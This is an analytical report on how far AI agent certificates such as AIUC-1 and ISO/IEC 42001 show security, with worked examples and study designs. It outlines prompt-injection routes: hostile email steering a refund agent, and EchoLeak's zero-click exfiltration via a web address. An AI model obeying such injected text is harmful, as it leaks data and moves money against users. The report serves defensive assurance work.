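| What the bank wants to claim | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | SOC 2 Type 2 report | AIUC-1 certificate and report | The bank's own test |
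|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor has a process for managing AI risks | Yes | Only for risks in the report's scope | Partly | No |
| The vendor's access controls worked for the past year | No | Yes, if the period was a year | Partly; evidence may cover a shorter time | No |
| The agent resisted prompt injection last quarter | No | No | Yes, for the tested configuration and attacks, if the results show it | Only if the bank tested last quarter |
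| An employee approves every large refund | No | Only if the auditor tested this control | Only if the vendor selected the optional control | Yes, together with the bank's logs |
| The agent can't refund more than $50 at this bank | No | No | Only if the bank uses the tested settings | Yes, on the day of the test |
| The bank gave the agent the right permissions | No | No | No | Yes |
| The agent can't be hacked | No | No | No | No |

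The bank's own test is the only evidence for the claim about its permissions and the strongest evidence for the claim about its refund limit.

### The vendor's certificate and the bank's deployment

AIUC warned the FSB that a provider's certificate, an attestation or a developer's own model documentation doesn't by itself show whether a bank has configured an agent properly. AIUC wanted a separate review of each important use, covering the data connections, tools, permissions, human oversight and limits that the bank has set up.

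Suppose the bank buys the refund agent to return overdraft fees. The auditor examined it with a $50 refund cap, access to one customer's orders at a time, and an employee approving anything unusual. The bank raises the cap to $500, connects the agent to its full transaction history, and switches off approval because the queue was too long. The certificate still accurately describes the configuration the auditor examined, but the bank now runs an agent that can pay out ten times as much and reveal far more customer data.

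Microsoft's customers have the same problem with Copilot. Collab365 points out that the certificate covers Microsoft's management of AI, not a customer's content, permissions or use of agents. Suppose a company left a page of salaries open to all its staff. Few employees would have found the page themselves, but an assistant that searches everything a user may read could include it in an answer. Microsoft's auditor can't find that page, and only the company can fix its permissions.

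The main argument for relying on shared audits is that they save time. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 banks buy the same agent and each spends 100 hours checking it, for a total of 20,000 hours. If 80 of each bank's 100 hours go to things that are the same for every customer, such as the vendor's code and servers, one shared audit of these would cut the total to 80 + 200 × 20, or 4,080 hours. The Cloud Security Alliance similarly promotes its registry as a way to reduce duplicated assurance work. A shared auditor can also get access to code and staff that a small bank would not get by itself.

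The argument holds for those 80 hours. AIUC recommended the same split, with pooled assurance and consistent disclosures for providers and a separate assessment by each institution, and wrote that neither replaces the other. After receiving a 100-page report, a bank is most tempted to skip the remaining 20 hours. It could use them to check its own limits, try to reach another customer's account, and feed the agent a few hostile documents in a test copy of its deployment.

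### Changes that undo a conclusion

Even if a bank does both kinds of checking, a material change can invalidate the result overnight. AIUC defines a material change as one that could reasonably alter the risk, the effectiveness of a control, the operating envelope or an earlier assurance conclusion. The size of the edit doesn't matter, so deleting one sentence can be material while completely redesigning the help page might not be.

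A new model can invalidate the attack test results, since models differ greatly in how well they resist prompt injection. An edited prompt can remove the instruction that kept the agent away from other customers' orders. A new tool lets the agent do something that nobody tested. A new permission can make an old tool more dangerous, for example if the refund function starts to allow $5,000 refunds. A new data source is easier to overlook because it doesn't let the agent take any new actions. But if the vendor connects the agent to a shared mailbox, anyone who can email that mailbox can put instructions in front of the agent.

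AIUC's list of triggers also includes events that don't change the software, such as a new group of customers, a serious incident or a new kind of attack. The bank has to watch for some of these itself, because a vendor may not know, for example, that the bank has started offering the agent to business customers with much larger accounts.

Adding a new model to a product can affect a management-system certificate and an agent certificate differently. Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot clears AI security audit once again* reports that Microsoft was adding Anthropic's Claude models to Copilot around the time of the 2026 audit. A company can keep its management-system certificate when it adds a model if it follows its own process for adding models. Sprinto writes that auditors review how a company introduced new language models when they recertify it. For an agent certificate, the attack results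 would come from tests of the product with the old model, so somebody would have to repeat the tests.

### A certified agent gets a new payment tool

Suppose an auditor examined the refund agent in March. In May, the vendor adds a tool that compensates a customer for a late parcel by transferring up to $50 to any bank account the customer names. The model, refund function and servers stay the same.

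The new tool carries more risk than the old one, though the two look similar. The price of the order limits a refund but not compensation. If refunds go back to the card that paid, a fraudster gains little from refunding strangers' orders, but a transfer can go to the fraudster's account. Even when both caps work as designed, one late parcel can cost $100.

| AIUC-1 requirement | What the vendor has to repeat or add |
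|---|---|
| C001, risk taxonomy | Add payments to an account chosen by an attacker, because C005 and C012 depend on this list |
| E004 and C002, approval and testing before release | Record who approved the tool, and test it before customers can use it |
| A003 and A006, data access and personal data | Check who can read account numbers and whether they leak into replies or logs |
| A008 and B008, credentials and connections | Store the key to the transfer service securely, and confirm that the service rejects callers without valid credentials |
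| B006 and D003, limits on actions and tool calls | Put the tool on the approved list, check the recipient and amount, and cap the total per order across both tools |
| B001 and D004, adversarial tests | Repeat the prompt injection and tool-call attacks with both tools connected |
| E015, logs | Confirm that the log includes every transfer, and compare it with the transfer service's own list |
| E001, plan for security breaches | Add a way to freeze transfers, which may be harder to reverse than card refunds |

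The vendor can leave its policy on training data unchanged, along with the evidence on generated code if the agent writes no code. AIUC generally prefers this kind of targeted reassessment to a full one, if someone can show which parts the change didn't affect. Showing that takes some work here, because the vendor has to describe the new tool to the model, and the description becomes part of the text the model reads before every reply. The agent might behave differently even in conversations unrelated to payments. Rerunning a random sample of the old tests would give some evidence of whether it does.

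AIUC-1 may not require the vendor to do any of this in May. E004's list of changes that need approval doesn't include new tools, permissions or data sources, and C002 requires testing before release only for changes that need approval. A careful vendor would treat the payment tool as a change to the user's workflow, which is on E004's list, but a careless one could cite AIUC's suggested 10% threshold and report that its test scores hadn't changed. The scores may well stay the same, since none of the old tests calls the new tool. AIUC could close this gap by copying the list of triggers it gave the FSB into E004.

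The bank can protect itself through its contract. AIUC lists change-notification obligations among the evidence an institution might keep on a high-risk system. The bank could require notice before any change to the model, instructions, tools or permissions, and could require new tools to be disabled by default. It would then see the new test results before deciding whether to use the payment tool. AIUC recommends this when a change takes a system outside its approved operating envelope.

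### Annual, quarterly or after each change

If the vendor takes no extra steps in May, the quarterly tests should cover the new tool in June, provided the testers know about it. The annual audit won't cover it until the following March. For a change made at a random time, the average wait is about six and a half weeks for a quarterly test and six months for an annual audit, and customers use the changed agent in the meantime. A review triggered by the change can happen before release, so in principle there is no wait.

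Change-triggered review also depends on the vendor to notice that a change is material and admit it, even though a review will delay the release. Under C002, the vendor's own staff do the testing. The vendor can't review a change it doesn't know about, such as an unannounced update by the company that supplies the model. Most vendors also couldn't complete a full review after every change. Schellman says a typical AIUC-1 assessment takes four to eight weeks, so a vendor that ships a material change every two weeks would never finish one assessment before the next was due.

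The three kinds of review work best together. The vendor runs a targeted test before each material change. AIUC's quarterly attacks then check the agent independently and can also catch unannounced model updates and new attack techniques. The annual audit suits controls that change slowly and need a long record, such as who may edit the agent's instructions. A buyer who can get only one of these for an agent that moves money should choose testing before each change, because a thief can exploit a new flaw in much less than six and a half weeks, the average wait between a change and the next quarterly test.

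HITRUST, a US organisation that certifies information security, treats a certificate as valid only for the systems and facilities in its scope. A holder that identifies a significant change must notify HITRUST, which decides what happens next. AIUC-1's July text has the vendor approve its own changes but doesn't require it to tell AIUC about them, although AIUC's contracts may do so.

### Flaws at two vendors that had passed audits

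Paradox.ai makes a hiring chatbot called Olivia. In February 2019, the company announced that it had completed audits for ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 Type 2, according to Krebs on Security (2025). On 30 June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry reported two serious flaws in McHire, the site where Olivia screens applicants for most McDonald's franchisees.

*Would you like an IDOR with that?*, the researchers' account on ian.sh, describes a review that took a few hours. They found a login page for Paradox.ai staff, typed "123456" as both username and password, and became administrators of a test restaurant. The site identified each applicant's chat by a number, and theirs was about 64 million. When they lowered the number, they received another applicant's name and contact details, because the server didn't check whether they had permission to see that information. They had also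 tried prompt injection on Olivia, but it failed, so a test limited to that attack would probably have found nothing wrong.

Paradox.ai disabled the login within two hours and confirmed the next day that it had fixed both problems. It said that the researchers had viewed only five chats containing candidates' information and that, according to its records, no other outsider had used the account. It also said that nobody had logged in to the account from 2019 until the researchers did, and that its annual penetration tests had missed the account.

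SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 both address weak passwords and forgotten accounts. An expert quoted by Communications of the ACM says that they describe the processes that were missing, and the article's list of missing controls includes regular reviews that would flag dormant privileged accounts. But Krebs on Security doesn't report the scope of either 2019 audit, or whether Paradox.ai still held a valid certificate and a current report in 2025. The company's explanation was that in 2019 it didn't hold its contractors to its internal security standards. The test account may have been outside the scope, or somebody may have created it after the auditors finished. The case therefore shows that a company that had once passed both audits later had a flaw of the kind they address, but not that an auditor examined this account and missed it.

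The second case, EchoLeak, was a prompt injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. SecurityWeek reported that an attacker could make Copilot send out a targeted organisation's private data without any action by a user. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended variant of a familiar attack. Hostile instructions lead the model to fetch private data and put it in a web address, and the data reaches the attacker's server when something opens that address.

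For several weeks in 2025, Copilot had both a new certificate and a critical flaw that Microsoft already knew about. The security firm Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. Microsoft announced the certificate on 25 March in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification* (Bell, 2025). Field Effect, a security vendor, reports that the flaw had a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. The public learned of it in June. Microsoft said that nobody had exploited it, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

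The scope is clearer than in the Paradox.ai case, because Microsoft lists Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat as the services its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers. The flaw was also in Microsoft's part of the system, since its record in GCVE, a public vulnerability database, classes Copilot as an exclusively hosted service. But this was a management-system certificate. An auditor could have asked whether Microsoft had a process for handling reports like Aim's, but the standard didn't require anyone to attack Copilot. The March 2026 audit recorded no nonconformities, but that result doesn't measure how well Copilot resists prompt injection either.

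## Measuring whether certified systems are more secure

Researchers found serious flaws in products from Paradox.ai and Microsoft, even though both companies had passed audits. These two cases don't show whether certified agents are safer in general, because uncertified vendors may have more flaws or worse ones. To find out, the bank would need to compare incident rates among certified vendors and similar uncertified ones.

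### Fewer incidents, and why

A bank choosing between two AI agents to handle refunds mainly wants to know whether certified vendors have fewer incidents, not why. If careful vendors are more likely to get certified, the certificate helps the bank find a careful vendor even if the audit changed nothing.

A regulator considering compulsory certification needs to know whether certification itself prevents incidents. If it only attracts vendors that were already careful, requiring it of careless ones may achieve little. The drafters of a standard need to know which controls reduce incidents. For example, three of AIUC-1's 51 requirements could account for the whole effect, while the other 48 add only cost.

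An invented example shows how easily a certificate's effect can be confused with differences between the vendors who get certified and those who don't. Suppose 2,000 vendors sell refund agents. Half are careful, and 2% of the careful ones have an incident in a given year. The other half are careless, and 8% of those have one. The certificate has no effect on security, but careful vendors find the audit easier, so 800 of them get certified, compared with 200 of the careless ones.

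The 1,000 certified vendors then have 16 + 16 = 32 incidents a year, and the 1,000 uncertified vendors have 4 + 64 = 68. The certified vendors have 53% fewer incidents entirely because of selection, meaning the difference in who applied. The next table adds errors in counting incidents.

| What somebody counts | Certified | Uncertified | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every incident | 32 | 68 | 53% |
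| Incidents that vendors notice and report: 90% of them at certified vendors, 45% at the others | 29 | 31 | 6% |
| Reported incidents, if certified vendors hide half of theirs and the others hide none | 16 | 68 | 76% |
| Only incidents in the certified product, against all incidents at uncertified vendors | 8 | 68 | 88% |

The certificate does not improve security in any of the four rows. Reporting bias can push the result either way. AIUC-1 calls for logs, so certified vendors may notice attacks that others miss, which makes them look less secure. But a vendor that fears losing its certificate has a reason not to report attacks. The last row shows a scope mismatch, assuming that 24 of the certified vendors' 32 incidents happened in products that no auditor had examined and that the certifier leaves these out.

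If researchers could tell careful vendors from careless ones, they would compare equally careful vendors and find the same 2% in both groups. But no database records how careful a vendor is, so they have to use substitutes such as a company's size, industry and earlier incidents.

### Whether certified companies meet the standard

If certified companies don't do what a standard requires, their incident rate is weak evidence of whether the required controls work. *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry* (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020) checked whether online shops do what PCI DSS requires. The standard requires shops to pass a quarterly scan, in which a scanning company probes the website from outside. Only large merchants also need an on-site audit, so most online shops rely on the scan and a questionnaire they fill in themselves.

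The researchers built an online shop with 35 planted flaws and ordered scans from six companies, four of which were on the industry's approved list. A scanner could detect 29 of the flaws from outside, and the rules required a shop to fix 26 of those to pass. After each scan, the researchers fixed only what the scanning company required, then ordered another.

All six companies certified the shop with major flaws still in place. The best scanner found 21 of the 29 flaws and left 7 in the certified version, while the worst found 7 and left 25. All six missed that the shop sent login details over an unencrypted connection. They did notice that its database was open to the internet, but only two required a repair. Better detection alone would not have fixed that flaw, because the other four knew about it and passed the shop anyway.

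Rahaman and colleagues then ran 17 light checks on 1,203 live shops and found at least one flaw that should have blocked certification on 86% of them. That figure sounds worse than it is, because the most common flaw, on 63% of the sites, was loading scripts without checking them for tampering. Only 5% had a database port open to the internet. The researchers assumed that the shops had passed a scan, since banks require one, but didn't confirm it for each shop. They measured flaws, not break-ins, and did not examine on-site audits.

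The experiment is good evidence that a small shop could pass a scan without complying with PCI DSS. It can't show whether certified shops suffered fewer thefts. The scans cost the researchers less than $1,200 in total, which is a strong reason to test auditors of AI agents by planting faults for them to find.

### Which companies apply

A certificate can be a bad sign if it is easy to get and attracts the companies that most need to look trustworthy. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, tested this on privacy seals, the badges that websites showed to reassure visitors. He compared lists of sites certified by TRUSTe and BBBOnLine with safety ratings for about half a million popular websites. The ratings came from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up for mailing lists and installed downloads to see which sites sent spam or spyware.

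| | Rated trustworthy | Rated untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| No TRUSTe seal | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 284 | 3 | 1.0% |
| No BBBOnLine privacy seal | 515,898 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

A seal should raise a visitor's confidence only if trustworthy sites are more likely to have it than untrustworthy ones:

Pr(seal | trustworthy) > Pr(seal | untrustworthy)

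The TRUSTe seal appeared on 874 of 516,183 trustworthy sites (0.17%) and 50 of 13,198 untrustworthy sites (0.38%). Untrustworthy sites were more than twice as likely to carry the seal, so a visitor who saw it had reason to be slightly more suspicious. The association remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail a test.

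BBBOnLine's seal did better, probably because applicants had to join a local branch of the Better Business Bureau and keep a satisfactory complaints record. Only three of the sites holding the seal were untrustworthy, so the difference from other sites could be due to chance. The strict checks were also slow. BBBOnLine reported only 631 certificates and later stopped accepting applicants.

Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. A more serious limitation is that SiteAdvisor penalised behaviour that TRUSTe's rules allowed, such as sending a new subscriber hundreds of emails a week. TRUSTe's seal covered what a site disclosed about its use of data, but many visitors probably read it as a general promise of good conduct.

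While Edelman's work was still circulating as a draft, TRUSTe (2006) replied that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. TRUSTe's account of certification's effect and Edelman's account of the companies that held it could both be right. If the worst sites applied and certification made them improve a little, they would still have been worse than sites that never applied.

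In Edelman's data, the share of untrustworthy sites among TRUSTe's members rose from 0% of 28 in January 1998 to 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. He applied recent ratings to all years, which assumes that sites didn't change much. The pattern is consistent with well-known companies adopting a seal first and later applicants using it to benefit from those companies' reputations. AIUC-1's early customers also include well-known companies, so later certificate holders may not be as good.

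### Before and after certification

To find out whether certification causes an improvement, researchers can follow the same organisations over time. Comparing them only before and after certification can mislead, because attacks may be rising or falling everywhere. For example, the share of certified hospitals with a breach might fall from 6% to 3%, while the share among similar uncertified hospitals falls from 7% to 6%. The certified group improved by three percentage points, but one of those points would probably have come without certification. A method called difference-in-differences subtracts that point and estimates the effect of certification at two points.

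Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, used this method to study American hospitals. A government programme encouraged hospitals to adopt electronic records, and participating hospitals attested that they had met its standards, which included protecting patients' data. Unlike in a SOC 2 attestation, the hospitals made this statement themselves. Kwon and Johnson matched hospitals that attested with hospitals that hadn't but had a similar estimated probability of attesting.

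Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and fell later. Attestation was not linked to deliberate breaches by insiders. The early rise in accidental breaches could mean that new systems confused people or that hospitals had become better at noticing mistakes, and it's impossible to tell which from breach counts alone.

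Matching gives better evidence than a simple comparison of holders and non-holders, but it accounts only for differences that researchers can observe. A determined new head of security, for example, could have led a hospital both to attest and to reduce its breaches. The hospitals were also adopting new record systems during these years, so the effect of the attestation is hard to isolate.

An earlier study by the same researchers, Kwon and Johnson's *Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (2013), found less benefit. It used data from 243 hospitals and measured compliance as the hospitals perceived it. Among hospitals with mature security operations, breaches reduced compliance, but compliance had no effect on actual security. If the same is true of agents, a certificate might help the least experienced vendors most, and a large software company might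 gain little except easier sales.

### What insurance claims can show

Cyber Essentials is a voluntary British certification scheme that dates from 2014 and covers five basic technical controls, including firewalls. At the basic level, the company assesses itself and someone verifies the answers. The higher level is called Cyber Essentials Plus. In an October 2024 speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a UK government minister said that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim than those without a certificate, and presented this as proof that the scheme works.

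An older figure is that companies with a Cyber Essentials certificate made 80% fewer insurance claims than companies without one. CyberSmart's *Key takeaways from the Cyber Essentials impact evaluation report* (2024) traces it to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review for 2023 and says that both groups had the same insurance policy. Differences in coverage therefore can't explain the gap, but other differences between the companies could.

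Those differences could be large, because the few organisations that take part are unlikely to be typical. The Record reported that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate in February 2024, about 0.6% of the more than five million that were eligible.

Still, selection alone would have to be very strong to produce a gap of 92%. If the certificate did nothing, holders could claim at 8% of the rate of non-holders only if some companies were at least 1 / 0.08 = 12.5 times as likely to claim as others, regardless of certification. In the example of the 2,000 vendors, the careless ones were only four times as likely to have an incident, so even perfect sorting would give a gap of 75%. A twelvefold difference is possible between a two-person office and a busy online retailer, but it is less plausible among companies of similar size. The scheme therefore probably prevents some claims, though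 the true effect could be much smaller than 92%.

Claims can also undercount incidents. Some providers include free insurance with a certificate, and a company that never chose its policy may forget to use it. A percentage reduction is also less reliable when it is based on few claims. If one group has 2 claims and another of equal size has 25, the reduction is 92%, the same as for 200 claims and 2,500, but a handful of unlucky companies could substantially change the first result.

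The UK government's *Cyber Essentials Impact Evaluation* reports what organisations think of certification. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified* dates the work to 2023. In the survey, 80% agreed that certification can reduce the cost of a common, unsophisticated attack, and 69% saw themselves as more competitive after certification. The answer about competitiveness is informative because companies know whether they win contracts. The answer about attack costs is mostly opinion, since a company can't see the attacks it would have suffered without the controls.

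St James's Place, a British wealth manager, provides a more useful comparison. It made Cyber Essentials Plus compulsory for the businesses in its partner network and reports about 80% fewer security incidents, according to IASME's *Cyber Essentials and Cyber Advisor Executive Summary 2023/2024*. IASME runs the scheme, so it had an incentive to pick a favourable example. But the mandate removes the main selection problem, because careless partners had to get certified too. There is no comparison with a similar network without the mandate over the same period, and some of the fall could also come from other measures St James's Place took at the time.

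### Breach counts from certifiers and from the news

HITRUST publishes a breach rate for the environments it certifies. The 2024 rate was 0.59%, a figure that depends on certificate holders reporting their breaches to HITRUST. It isn't directly comparable with the much higher rates found in surveys of companies, because an environment is only part of a company.

Suppose 100 companies each run ten environments and certify one of them. In a year, five companies suffer a breach, each in one environment at random, so the certificate has no effect. On average, 0.5 breaches occur in the 100 certified environments, and the certifier reports a rate of 0.5% although 5% of the companies had a breach. A fair comparison would need similar uncertified environments with the same reporting rules. HITRUST's figure does at least have a denominator, which lists of breached certificate holders usually lack.

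ISMS-P is South Korea's national certificate for information security and the protection of personal data. Lotte Card, which held the certificate, suffered a large breach in 2025. In November of that year, the online retailer Coupang, also a holder, disclosed a breach that affected about 33.7 million accounts. The government responded in December with plans for a stricter scheme, including more technical checks on site and the withdrawal of certificates for serious defects.

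The breaches gave the government good reason to ask what the auditors had missed. They don't show that certified companies are less secure than others, because a retailer with tens of millions of customers is more likely both to hold a certificate and to attract attackers. The reform could produce better evidence if the government publishes breach rates for certified and comparable uncertified companies, before and after the change. Closer checks may uncover old breaches, so the published rate for certified companies could rise at first, as accidental breaches did in the hospitals.

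### What developers disclose about agents

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides a baseline for what buyers could learn about agents from public sources. It covers 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025 and records 45 facts about each, including eight about safety and evaluation. The researchers gave developers four weeks to make corrections, but only four of the 30 provided substantive comments.

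| What the researchers looked for | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No compliance standard documented, such as SOC 2 or ISO/IEC 27001 | 5 |
| No results of internal safety tests disclosed | 25 |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 |
| Third-party testing documented | 3 |
| A system card about the agent itself and not only its model | 4 |
| Known incidents or reported security concerns | 8 |

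Most developers could therefore point to a certificate or an audit report, but very few had published test results for the agent. HubSpot, which sells a platform for building business agents, is typical. It documented SOC 2 compliance and named the company that ran a penetration test, but didn't give the test's methods or results.

The last row of the table can't show whether certified agents have fewer incidents. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent for which the researchers found information on all eight safety items, and it was also one of the eight agents with known incidents or concerns. Outsiders study popular products more closely, and a developer that discloses more gives them more to report. An obscure agent may have no recorded incidents only because nobody has examined it.

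Staufer and colleagues used only public information, so they could have missed thorough tests that developers ran but didn't publish. They also left out agents built for a single domain, so their figures don't cover specialised products such as the refund agent. The figures also predate most of the AIUC-1 certificates that vendors announced in 2026. A later count with the same 45 items could show whether certified vendors disclose more than others, but not whether their agents are harder to attack.

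### Test results and claims that certifiers already hold

AIUC could publish some of those data, since it already holds the results of each agent's first tests and later quarterly tests. If it released anonymized results for all its customers, outsiders could see how much agents improve during certification and whether the improvement lasts.

Such results can be misleading if AIUC retests only the attacks that worked. A model may follow hostile text on one attempt and refuse the same text on the next. Suppose 80 attacks each work half the time. About 40 succeed in the first round. If the tester repeats only those 40, about 20 succeed in the second round, and the agent seems to have become more secure because the number of successful attacks has halved, although nobody changed it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The tester can avoid it by repeating all 80 attacks.

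The strength of the attack also has to stay the same between tests. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) illustrates how much this matters with published results for an early version of GPT-4. Researchers gave the model an email address and then tried to make it reveal the address. It did so in none of the trials when they simply asked, in 51% after they showed it one example of a model giving such an address away, and in 84% after three examples. The model is long out of date, but the point still applies to retests. With rates like these, a vendor that used the three-example attack in January and the plain request in April could report a fall from 84% to zero without changing its agent.

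Even if an agent becomes more secure after certification, certification may not be the cause. Developers released models in 2026 that resisted prompt injection much better than their predecessors, so a vendor that switched to a newer model would have improved its agent's security even without AIUC certification. Measuring the effect of certification requires comparing certified agents with uncertified ones that face the same attacks in the same months.

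AIUC's partner insurers also have claims data from the vendors they insure, which could eventually show which kinds of certified agents cause expensive losses. The data would leave out losses below the deductible and losses at uninsured vendors, and an insurer that requires a certificate would have no uncertified customers for comparison. Vendors such as Fieldguide and Cursor had held their certificates for less than a year by autumn 2026, so any claims history was still short.

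### A study that could answer the question

The cleanest way to remove selection bias is to randomize when vendors that have already applied for a certificate start the process. Few firms can audit against AIUC-1, so some applicants may have to wait anyway. AIUC could pick at random which applicants start now and which start in a year, and researchers would compare the two groups during that year. Both groups would have similar proportions of careful and careless vendors, even if nobody can observe how careful each vendor is.

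Vendors on the waiting list would lose sales, so the study might have to offer them a discount. Some would also start fixing their agents early, which would make certification look less effective than it is. If AIUC refused a lottery, researchers could match certified vendors with uncertified ones on product type, tools, number of customers and incident record. They should also match on the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all the agents they examined used models from three families, so one new attack could hit many vendors at once.

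Every participant, certified or not, would have to report incidents under the same definition. For refund agents, an incident could be any payment that broke the written refund policy because of hostile text. Each vendor would submit a report every month, even if nothing had happened, so that researchers could tell a month without incidents from a missing report. Researchers would check a sample of reports against the payment processor's records, and the people classifying incidents wouldn't know which vendors had a certificate. Reports would stay confidential so that vendors wouldn't lose customers for reporting honestly.

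The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of threat and incident information second in importance among their priorities for AI security, and protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh. That order makes sense for measuring whether audits improve security, since nobody can find out whether they work without incident reports.

The study also needs a rule for incidents that the customer helped cause, such as a bank losing money because it raised its agent's refund cap. The study could count all incidents and separately mark those that happened within the operating limits the auditor examined. Comparing only the marked incidents would repeat the scope mismatch unless researchers applied the same kind of limits to the uncertified agents.

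### How many vendors it would take

Suppose 5% of uncertified vendors have an incident in a year and certification halves this to 2.5%. A study normally aims for 5% significance, which means that a useless certificate would show a statistically significant difference only 5% of the time. It also aims for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. The number of vendors in each group is then

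n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two incident rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance and power. With 5% and 2.5%, n is about 900, so the study needs 1,800 vendors in all. Even then, the researchers would expect only about 45 incidents in one group and 23 in the other.

| Outcome | Without certification | With certification | Vendors per group |
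|---|---|---|---|
| Incident within a year | 5% | 2.5% | About 900 |
| Incident within a year, smaller effect | 5% | 4% | About 6,700 |
| Incident within a year, rarer incidents | 1% | 0.5% | About 4,700 |
| Agent fails a blind attack test | 40% | 20% | About 80 |

Agent certification is far from the numbers in the first three rows. If five accredited firms each completed 20 AIUC-1 audits a year, they would need nine years to certify 900 vendors. Following 300 vendors for three years would give about as much information as following 900 for one, but in that time AIUC would publish around twelve releases of the standard and the vendors would replace their models, so researchers would be measuring an average over several different certificates.

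A clean record in a small group can't settle the question either. Suppose 50 certified vendors go a year without an incident. If certification had halved each vendor's annual risk from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of this would be 0.975^50, or 28%. If certification had done nothing, the chance would be 0.95^50, or 8%. The result favours certification but doesn't rule out that it had no effect.

A study that offers certification instead of assigning it needs even more vendors. Suppose researchers offer free audits to a random half of vendors, 60% of those accept, and 10% of the other half buy a certificate anyway. If certification halves the risk, the two groups' incident rates will be 3.5% and 4.75%, and the study will need almost 4,000 vendors in each group.

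Cyber Essentials already has enough participants for a study of this size. The UK government counted 38,591 basic certificates and 12,477 Plus certificates in the year to June 2025. IASME says a funded programme helped 311 small and vulnerable organisations get Cyber Essentials Plus for free. If a future programme has more applicants than free places, the government could assign the places by lottery and later compare incidents or insurance claims between the applicants who got a place and those who didn't. This would show how much of the reported 92% difference in insurance claims comes from the certificate, though not whether AIUC-1 works.

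### Blind retests and single controls

For agents, attack tests could show whether certified systems are more secure much sooner than incident counts could, because real incidents are rare and testers can attack every agent in the study. A team that doesn't know which agents are certified would attack copies of all of them, with the same access, tools and number of days for each. It would use new attacks, since certified vendors have already seen the ones AIUC uses. If the team gets 40% of uncertified agents and 20% of certified ones to take an unauthorised action, about 80 agents per group would be enough to detect this difference.

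The testers would have to choose the date themselves and attack the version that customers use. Otherwise, a vendor could switch on extra filters for the test. Even a clear result would leave some doubt about real losses, since attacks on the agent alone would miss a flaw like Paradox.ai's old test account.

A laboratory can test which controls improve security without studying hundreds of vendors. It can build eight versions of a mock refund agent, one for each on/off combination of three controls: a policy check before each tool call, human approval above $50, and a filter for hostile text. It then runs the same attacks against all eight. Comparing the four versions that have the policy check with the four that don't shows the check's average effect, and comparing individual versions shows whether the check still helps when the filter is on.

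AIUC could use such results to decide which optional controls to make mandatory. Researchers would need to repeat the experiment with other models and other kinds of agent, because a filter that helps a weak model a lot may add very little to a strong one. Human approval is the hardest of the three to test this way, since an employee who expects an attack during a laboratory test will read requests more carefully than one who approves refunds all day.
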